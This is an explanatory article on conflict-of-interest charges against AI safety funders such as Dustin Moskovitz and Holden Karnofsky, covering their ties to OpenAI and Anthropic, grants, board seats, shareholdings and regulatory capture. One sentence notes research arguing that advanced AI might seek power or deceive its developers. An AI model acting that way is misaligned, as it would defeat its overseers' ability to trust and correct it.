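# Conflict-of-interest charges against AI safety funders with stakes in AI companies

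## What is the charge, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. A few rich donors fund much of this work, and some of them own, or have owned, shares in companies that build such systems. Since 2023, critics in the press, the technology industry and the White House have objected that these donors stand to profit from the rules their grantees ask for.

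In its strongest form, the charge is that people who own parts of AI companies fund research nonprofits, policy fellowships and journalism programmes that warn about AI, and profit as a result. On this account, the warnings build support for rules that burden small firms more than large ones, or that create work for testers funded by the same donors. The rules raise the value of the donors' companies, and some of the gain pays for more warnings. Bass (2026), an online commentator who posted a version of this argument in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off".

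The critics differ over intent. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a deliberate strategy. Bass thinks the financial incentives would sustain the loop whatever anyone intended. Intent is harder to prove because nobody can observe a donor's motives directly, while shareholdings, grants and the wording of bills are mostly documented.

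### The company and the people

Anthropic develops and sells large AI models under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with a social mission. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

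Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting board observer. The couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

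Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is another large donor to AI safety. In 2021 he led Anthropic's Series A, the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy, Mathews and Goldman reported the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). Both Amodeis are among Anthropic's seven founders, each of whom holds shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

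Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models.

Many donors and staff in this field come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard describes it as one of the most contested ideas in Washington, where many in the Trump administration think it feeds exaggerated fears about AI. That helps to explain why critics tend to speak of a single network with a single purpose. But people in the network disagree with each other. On the day before the listing, Hendrycks's organisation signed a statement against the company and announced it under the headline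 *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Neither fact removes a financial stake, but both count against the view that the whole network is working to raise one company's share price.

### Stakes and grants

A stake is a share of a company's ownership, and it is worth that share multiplied by the value of the whole company. That value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so it rises when the company gains customers or when a rule keeps competitors out. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, which made 1 percent of the company worth $600 million. At $1.5 trillion, 1 percent is worth $15 billion. An early holder who never sold would have gained somewhat less than those figures suggest, because a company issues new shares when it raises money, and each old share then represents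 a smaller percentage of the company.

A gain in a stake's value becomes cash only when the holder sells. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. Its stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying customers. A stock market listing is usually followed by a lock-up, a period in which earlier shareholders may not sell. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

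A grant, unlike an investment, gives the funder no shares, so the funder gains nothing financially if the organisation later becomes much more valuable. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on and also invested in Anthropic.

Still, a grant can serve a private interest indirectly. It might benefit a relative or housemate of the person who approves it, or it might pay for a campaign that raises the value of something the giver owns. Most of the charges are of the second kind. A grant also gives the recipient an interest in getting the next one. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the field's next wave of money to AI companies' stock market listings. If that is right, a safety group can have a reason to welcome a high share price even if it owns no shares.

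### What makes it a conflict

Most later writers use or argue with the definition that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in a short medical journal article, *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Thompson distinguished two interests. The primary interest is whatever a person's professional role obliges them to serve, such as a doctor's patients or the integrity of a scientist's results. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. The secondary interest is usually not wrong in itself. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than, say, ambition.

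The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee on medical ethics, builds on Thompson's account. It counts favours to family and friends among the secondary interests, so a marriage can create a conflict even if no money changes hands. It also says that a conflict exists whether or not the interest sways anyone.

The philosopher Michael Davis argues that a professional is useful only if others can rely on her independent judgement, and that a conflict of interest makes her less reliable than she would otherwise be. In *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, he considers an engineering professor whose university wants her on a committee that awards research money she has applied for herself. Davis writes that even she cannot know whose interest she will in fact serve. She may score rival proposals too harshly, or she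 may notice the temptation to do so, overcorrect, and score them too generously.

Corruption differs from a conflict of interest because it requires that someone has actually used a position of trust for private gain. The National Academies committee likewise treats judgement that money has actually distorted as a separate offence that needs its own procedures. A finding of conflict describes a person's situation, not their character. Saying "I would never let money influence me" therefore does not answer the charge, and proof that somebody owned shares does not establish that they did anything wrong.

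Writers on ethics disagree about how to treat the appearance of a conflict. McDonald's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* includes appearances in the definition, so a private interest counts if it is large enough to appear to influence official duties. The National Academies committee distrusts a separate category of "perceived" conflicts because it lets the suspicions of uninformed people count against proper conduct. Davis's test seems the most useful. He considers a conflict merely apparent if more information would dispel it. An apparent conflict is then a situation that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict of interest, even if no real influence is possible. For example, an official who sold her shares last year but is still listed on an old public register of shareholders has an apparent conflict. If she still owned the shares, she would have an actual conflict, even if she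 behaved impeccably.

Donors fit these definitions less neatly than doctors do. Someone who spends their own money on a cause has not promised anyone impartial judgement. The situation is different when the money belongs to a charitable foundation, which must serve charitable ends, or when the people it pays for advise lawmakers. *Conflict of interest in government* (Fung and Thompson, 2024) holds that an official's role makes the public interest primary. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a congressional office clearly holds a position of trust. It is harder to say how much of that trust extends to the funder, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

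Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee's criteria are how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. The committee would generally measure a financial interest against the typical income of people in the same profession. By that logic, a sum that would transform a researcher's life might matter little to a co-founder of Facebook, although the committee also cites evidence that even small gifts can influence decisions.

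### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve a firm or industry instead of the public, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Capture concerns the rules, while conflict of interest concerns someone's position, and either can occur without the other. A company that lobbies in its own name for a rule that hurts its competitors may bring about capture without a conflict of interest, since everyone knows it is acting for itself. A person with a serious conflict may bring about no capture, because the bill he campaigns for never becomes law or would cost his own company money.

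The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how people with moral motives and people seeking profit come to support the same regulations. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors. Yandle argued that industry wants regulators to protect it from competition, technological change and losses. He cited a thirteenth-century example in which London's weavers secured a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London standard.

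Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people. They don't need to conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere. The accusation against the AI safety funders is that the same person is both the moral advocate and the one who profits. Even if this is true, it does not settle whether the law is a good one, since Sunday closing could reduce drinking and enrich bootleggers at the same time. Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

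### Four questions to ask of each charge

The charges against different people involve different facts, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. Was there a real financial or family interest?
2. Did the person hold a position of trust or influence over the matter?
3. Would the policy they backed have raised the value of the interest?
4. Did the person disclose the interest, manage it or give it up?

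A yes to the first two questions is enough for a conflict of interest, provided the decision could move the interest up or down. A shareholder who would lose money from a strict rule also has a conflict, and the temptation is to favor a lenient one. The third question bears on capture and is usually the hardest, because it requires estimating how a law would affect a company's profits. The last question concerns conduct. *Conflict of Interest*, an encyclopedia entry on business ethics, gives the standard advice, which is to avoid conflicts where possible, and otherwise to disclose them and, if possible, step out of the decision.

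Suppose a retired engineer owns 2 percent of a $20 million company that makes smoke alarms, so her stake is worth $400,000. She also chairs a fire-safety charity, which asks the state legislature to require alarms in every rented home.

She has a financial interest, and she has influence because legislators treat the charity as impartial. Whether the policy would make her richer depends on its wording. If the bill allows any certified alarm, every manufacturer would sell more, and a rise in her company's value to $25 million would earn her $100,000. A bill that required a sensor only her company makes would earn her far more and would look a lot like regulatory capture. A bill that required sprinklers instead of alarms would probably cost her money. She told the charity's board about her shares, but the charity left them out of its letters to legislators. So she has a conflict of interest,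 even though smoke alarms may save lives, and it has not been disclosed to the legislators who rely on the charity's impartiality.

Now suppose she gives the shares to the charity. She can no longer profit from them, but the charity's budget rises and falls with the value of an alarm manufacturer. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer in early 2025 raises a similar difficulty.

The disputes unfolded in this order:

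- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI, and critics object to the personal ties between the two.
- October 2023: Politico publishes Bordelon's report on the AI fellows in Washington.
- July 2024: Opponents of SB 1047 point to Hendrycks's role in Gray Swan.
- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture.
- September 2026: Bass publishes his post, and three days later Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a related charge.
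- November 2026: Days after Anthropic's listing, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, calls for scrutiny of the company's early backers and names Moskovitz and Tallinn.

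## Did family ties shape Open Philanthropy's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so the money bought no stake. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

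Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed the engagement in its public account of the grant. It also said that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The argument since then has been about whether people with such ties should have taken part in the decision, and what the ties came to be worth after Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

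### The reasons for the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a partnership. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week, and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

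Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It wanted to be close to an industry group that employed top researchers, advanced the field, and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, fitted best. Vicarious, another AI company, might have fitted too, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

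The sum was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in this area, and Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" but gave partial reasons. One was that it would accept a small chance of a very large effect. Another was that OpenAI had plenty of other income, so Open Philanthropy would not fund an uncomfortable share of the budget.

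The forecast about OpenAI's importance proved correct, which helps the grant's defenders, because someone who only wanted to do friends a favour would have needed luck to choose such a good argument for it. It is less clear whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. Karnofsky had been on the board for more than three years, with safety as his particular concern, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because they worried that it was giving safety research less emphasis.

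### Who judged the proposal?

Open Philanthropy did not name the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. It said only that this person had reviewed but not written the public account of the grant, and that OpenAI staff had also reviewed it. One critic presumed that the investigator was not Karnofsky, but that person would still have worked for an organisation Karnofsky ran.

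The technical advisers' role is more awkward, because Dario Amodei and Christiano were both advisers and OpenAI employees. Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again before it settled on the grant. It did not name the advisers it had asked, or report that these two had stood aside. If they took part, OpenAI employees helped assess OpenAI for the grant.

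The personal ties also appear in the argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs among the reasons to expect productive communication. A partnership probably does work better between people who know each other, but the same relationships could bias the funder's judgment. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, and living with two of OpenAI's researchers would have made that easier for Karnofsky to believe. Michael Davis's point about the engineering professor applies to Karnofsky too, who could not have known how much the friendships affected his view.

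When people discussed the grant on the effective altruists' online forum, one participant saw no conflict of interest because they had assumed that everyone involved worked for Open Philanthropy. Another replied that Amodei and Christiano worked for the recipient. This critic took no position on whether the grant was unprincipled, but argued that such arrangements undermine trust in the movement's institutions. If people routinely avoided even the appearance of impropriety, the critic said, they wouldn't have to argue over how suspicious each case looks.

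By the previous section's definition, Karnofsky had an actual conflict of interest in 2017. He was responsible for directing charitable money well, and the money was going to the employer of his housemates, one of whom was his future brother-in-law. His own financial interest was slight, because Daniela Amodei did not join OpenAI until 2018 and there were no shares for anyone to hold. He did gain a position of influence, which can tempt people as much as money does.

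Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties, but nothing in its account of the process suggests that anyone stepped out of the decision because of them. Full recusal would have been difficult because the proposal was built around Karnofsky's board seat. However, someone with no ties to OpenAI could have assessed the proposal, and a different director could have been chosen. Open Philanthropy might plausibly have chosen OpenAI anyway, since DeepMind, the other candidate, belonged to Google and had no nonprofit board for a donor to join. The conflict of interest was real, but there is no good evidence that it changed the result.

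### On OpenAI's board

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017. After she joined OpenAI, she and her brother Dario both became vice-presidents, and some critics list these promotions straight after the grant, as though it had led to them. The order is correct, but it is weak evidence that the grant caused the promotions, because Dario was already a prominent researcher and boards do not usually choose vice-presidents.

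The change in OpenAI's structure matters more. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in which staff could hold equity, and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, acquired some. He was now a director of an organisation in which his wife had a financial interest, which had not been the case when Open Philanthropy wrote its disclosure. He has since disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He stepped down from OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law had left to start a competitor.

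### Disclosure moves indoors

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publicly disclosing personal relationships between its staff and its grantees, and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. It kept a few where the relationship had already been discussed in public, or where readers needed to know about it to understand the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. Staff still had to report relationships internally.

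Open Philanthropy said that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept the option of disclosing a relationship when doing so would help others learn from its work.

Much of the criticism of this policy came from effective altruists themselves. One pointed out that if Open Philanthropy made a grant like the OpenAI one today, it might not mention the ties publicly. Another compared the policy with those of other foundations and objected that Open Philanthropy did not require staff with a conflict to withdraw from a decision, but only took the conflict into account before deciding. The same person thought Open Philanthropy had been fairly open about Karnofsky's marriage. They also asked whether stricter rules would have led to different grants and whether those would have been better or worse,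 but nobody has a good answer.

The privacy argument deserves some weight. AI safety is a small field in which colleagues often date, marry and share houses, and a junior researcher at a grantee has not agreed to have her private life on a funder's website. For this reason, one participant in the forum discussion asked another to delete a reference to somebody's relationship. But the argument is much weaker for people who control large budgets. Ajeya Cotra, who came to lead Open Philanthropy's AI funding, is married to Christiano. He had advised Open Philanthropy in various roles since 2012 and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit in the field she funded. Karnofsky had also advised that nonprofit. None of this is evidence of a bad grant, but under the new policy outsiders could not count on learning of such ties from the grant descriptions.

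Privacy is also no reply to the complaint about recusal. A grantmaker can step out of a decision without anyone telling the public why.

### Which grants could Karnofsky influence?

No Open Philanthropy grant to Anthropic has come to light. Moskovitz invested early in the company, but not through Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's defenders on the forum called it a big stretch to treat that investment as a conflict of interest for the grantmaker, and that narrow point is reasonable.

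But a grantmaker can affect a company without funding it. Open Philanthropy paid for AI policy work, including the fellows in congressional offices whom Bordelon described, and lawmakers were deciding whether and how to regulate companies like Anthropic. From 2021 one of the people running Open Philanthropy was married to Anthropic's president. His influence over its grants changed as his job did:

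| Period | Karnofsky's position | Influence over Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Head of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI director | Full |
| 2021 to early 2023 | Helps to run Open Philanthropy | Full or shared |
| Early 2023 to April 2024 | On leave, then in a new role on AI at Open Philanthropy | Unclear |
| April 2024 to January 2025 | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank | No formal authority |
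| Since January 2025 | Anthropic employee | No formal authority |

In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), Alexander Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, said that Karnofsky had helped run the organisation through July 2023 and was leaving it on 29 April 2024. It is unclear how much say Karnofsky had over AI grants in the nine months between, and it seems to have been unclear to people at the time. He said he was leaving partly because Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

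### His policy work and his own account of the conflict

When Karnofsky took leave in early 2023, he meant to explore safety standards for AI that companies would adopt voluntarily at first and governments might enforce later. A critic on the forum argued that AI companies could easily end up with standards designed to look helpful and so keep governments away. The critic added that someone with a financial interest might drift towards such standards through self-deception.

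Karnofsky answered that his wife had pledged to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings when he was not sure the other person knew about it. He added that he might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, or conclude that he could not work in the area at all. He also said that much of the advice on standards would come from AI companies' own employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, and he did not think they could be excluded from the discussion because of it.

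Karnofsky faced more pointed questions when he moved to Carnegie in 2024. Berger said Karnofsky would study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot early warning signs of them, and which protective measures mattered, such as strong information security. Karnofsky said he had already been doing this work for about a year. One questioner guessed that he was among the ten or so people in the world who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether the couple would sell the equity.

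He replied that his wife was not planning to divest in full. He said the decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and selling them would do little to help, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president. He acknowledged "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and said people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his statements. But he added that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect.

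Whether his proposals would cost Anthropic money depends on what one compares them with. Tests, security requirements and possible delays probably would cost it money compared with no rules at all, but standards of the kind he worked on look cheap next to a pause or a strict licensing system. Anthropic also adopted its own policy of this kind in 2023, so a general requirement would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival starting from nothing. A person in Karnofsky's position might sincerely support regulation and still, without noticing, settle on a version that was acceptable to his family. His public support for a pause is some evidence against that, because a self-interested shareholder would be very unlikely to ask for one, but it is not decisive, since he had no power to bring one about.

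His policy work therefore carried a serious conflict of interest, by his own admission. He handled it fairly well, since he told people about it and had no authority over grants from April 2024. The earlier period, from Anthropic's founding in 2021 until his leave, is harder to defend. He was helping to run a grantmaker that paid for AI policy work while his wife was president of a company that such policy would affect, and the grantmaker's rules did not require him to recuse himself. It is unknown whether he did so informally on particular grants.

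### The Anthropic board seat

Besides Karnofsky, another link was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and also sat on Anthropic's board. He resigned from the board in 2024, saying the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy.

Several observers thought he had made the wrong choice. One saw no conflict, reasoning that a company that wanted strong regulation should have no trouble with a director who argued for it, and that if Anthropic did, something was wrong at Anthropic. Others thought the board seat mattered more than his other job, because Open Philanthropy could have replaced him with someone of similar views. One of them had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded little applied policy work anyway, and mostly things Anthropic supported, such as the science of testing AI models and money for the federal standards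 agency. No count of grants backed this up. If it is right, the seat may have done no harm because the two organizations rarely disagreed, but the overlap in personnel may be part of the reason they rarely disagreed.

Muehlhauser's own reading seems sounder. A director has duties to the company, even one with a social mission, while the head of a charity's policy programme should judge proposed rules without regard to their effect on any one firm. He could not be sure of doing both. His resignation ended the conflict, but only after he had spent time in both posts.

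His seat was due to pass in July 2024 to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to choose a majority of the directors. Here too critics found people they recognised. All of the trust's first five members had some connection with Open Philanthropy:

- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with more than $40 million of its money.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that had received more than $100 million from it over seven years.
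- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.
- Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, for more than half of that time as chief of staff.
- The fifth was Christiano.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, described the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The critics' list does not contradict the claim of financial disinterest, because a grant from Open Philanthropy to Evidence Action gives Bahl no reason to want a higher Anthropic share price. But the list does show that Anthropic drew the trustees, who were supposed to restrain it, from a small circle. People who share a funder and friends may be slower to challenge each other, and it is harder for outsiders to believe they are independent.

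### How large is the family's interest now?

Daniela Amodei held 241,408,940 Class A shares on 30 September 2026, including some stock options and share awards, according to Financial Express's summary of the amended prospectus. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20.0 billion. On 28 November, when Anthropic's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, they would have been worth over $13 billion.

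Most of this wealth is very recent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that the prospectus used a price of $17.66 a share for awards outstanding at the end of 2025. At that price, the same number of shares comes to about $4.3 billion. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put each founder's holding at $14 billion by late October 2026 and noted that the founders have promised to give most of it away. The company also continues to add to her interest. More than $13 million of her $16.41 million pay for 2025 came as share awards and options.

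If the 80 percent pledge covers the whole holding and she keeps to it, about $4.0 billion would remain at the offer price. By the National Academies committee's standard, which compares an interest with typical professional income, that is still enormous for someone who works on safety policy. The pledge reduces what the couple could spend on themselves but does not bring their interest close to zero.

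Karnofsky's argument about voting rights is also weaker now. When he made it in 2024, selling the shares might have weakened the founders' control. Since the listing, that control has come mainly from a single special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the listing and keep about 3.2 percent of the Class A stock, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent of the votes, so each founder's remaining shares would carry about 1.6 percent. Daniela Amodei could give away nearly all her shares over time and the founders would still have their majority.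 Karnofsky's other two reasons still hold, since the shares are hers and he would still be married to the president if she gave them up.

### Working for Anthropic

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman learned of the hire after he updated his LinkedIn profile, and the company then confirmed it. As a "member of technical staff", he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's protocols for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Kaplan is one of the seven founders, so Karnofsky's manager is also his wife's business partner. She is now chair of the board as well as president.

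In one respect, this period raises the fewest conflict-of-interest concerns of the three, because Karnofsky no longer controls charitable money and anyone who hears him speak for Anthropic knows that it pays him. US securities rules also add a check that did not exist while the company was private. A listed company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a close relative of a director or senior executive has a material interest, which normally includes the relative's pay.

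The conflict of interest is now inside the company. In a policy of this kind, Anthropic promises to limit itself, and a strict version could delay products and cost the founders money. Every employee with shares who works on the policy faces some of that pressure, but very few have a spouse with a $20 billion holding. Karnofsky may well be among the best-qualified people to write it, having spent years on the subject before he joined. Outsiders should still treat the result as a company's own rules, written partly by a member of the president's family, rather than as an independent safety standard.

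Other staff have followed the same route. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He had worked there full-time since 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. Moves like this raise the worry that someone who hopes for a job may go easy on the future employer, as with regulators who go on to work for the companies they regulated.

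There is no sign of that in Carlsmith's case. His team's work was research, and much of his own argued that advanced AI might seek power or deceive its developers, which is unflattering to a company that builds it. He wrote that the team had wanted its reports to be useful to a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff. Such a reader could follow the reasoning and find mistakes without having to trust anyone's impartiality. Open Philanthropy's grant decisions offered less of this protection, because the organisation kept much of the reasoning private and, after August 2017, most of the relationships as well.

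## Did Dustin Moskovitz stand to profit from the AI policy work he funded?

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic himself in 2021, whereas Karnofsky's interest in the company came through his wife. For almost four years, Moskovitz would have kept any profit on his shares. During that time, Good Ventures funded think tanks and fellows who advised Congress and federal agencies on AI. In early 2025, he and Tuna gave the shares to a nonprofit, and he says neither of them can gain from the shares anymore. Their spokesman has declined to name the nonprofit.

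### What he bought

Anthropic announced its Series A on 28 May 2021. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists Moskovitz among the investors who joined Tallinn in the round. The others included Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. They bought preferred stock, whose owners usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders do.

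Moskovitz's contribution to the $124 million is not public. The New York Times wrote, in the article Jacobine excerpted, that he had helped get the company off the ground. That could mean he also invested in a seed round before the Series A, but the Series A is the only purchase with a known date.

Board observers normally attend directors' meetings and read the board's papers, so in that role Moskovitz probably knew more about Anthropic's plans than most shareholders did. It is unclear how long he held the role.

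Anthropic was not an obvious way to make money in 2021. According to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, venture capital firms passed on it for years because they thought its unusual structure and focus on safety made it a poor investment. This makes Moskovitz's explanation easier to believe. He told Politico in 2023 that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of very powerful AI.

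All figures for his stake are outside estimates. Forbes valued it at about $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated it at up to 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. By comparison, Newcomer reported that no venture firm owned more than 2 percent shortly before the listing.

The two Forbes estimates are consistent if $500 million was the stake's value around the time of the gift, since 0.8 percent of Anthropic was worth $480 million at the January 2025 valuation. Anthropic's value rose during 2025, so if $500 million was the stake's value in November, the stake was smaller than 0.8 percent.

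| Date | Value of Anthropic | 0.8 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $4.1 billion | $33 million |
| January 2025 | $60 billion | $480 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 19 November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $12 billion |

The 2023 valuation comes from Fan and Nguyen. Nolan (2026) reported the $965 billion valuation when Anthropic filed for its listing. The last column is a rough guide because each new issue of shares reduced early holders' percentage stakes.

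### Politico's charge

In October 2023, Bordelon published the first full statement of the charge in Politico, connecting the grants to the shareholding. As well as the AI fellows' salaries, the article described Open Philanthropy's funding of several of the places where Washington was working out its AI rules, and the ties between Open Philanthropy's backers and the companies those rules would cover.

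The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

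Think tanks received much more. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI to RAND, a large think tank that the federal government relies on for technical advice.

Bordelon described ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Moskovitz had a known stake only in Anthropic. Besides the 2017 grant, he had business ties to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana. These ties gave Moskovitz reasons to stay on good terms with Altman, but they would not have made him richer when OpenAI grew. The New York Times reported that he later fell out with OpenAI's leaders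 as it became more of a business.

Critics thought he might profit from AI licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for one and so lock in the lead of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There was some evidence of such a push. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was not final and that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence its recommendations.

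The proposal went out in the same month as the $5.5 million grant, but if 40 staffers had seen it by 19 April, Alstott had probably written it before the grant could have paid for anything. Anthropic was not asking for licences, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A company can profit from a rule it opposes, and Open Philanthropy's critics and its spokesman disagreed about whether Anthropic would have profited from this one. Bordelon reported nothing to suggest that Moskovitz and Anthropic were working towards licensing together.

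### The ethics complaint and the replies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, so the complaint was about ethics, not law. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain, calling this "a conflict of interest."

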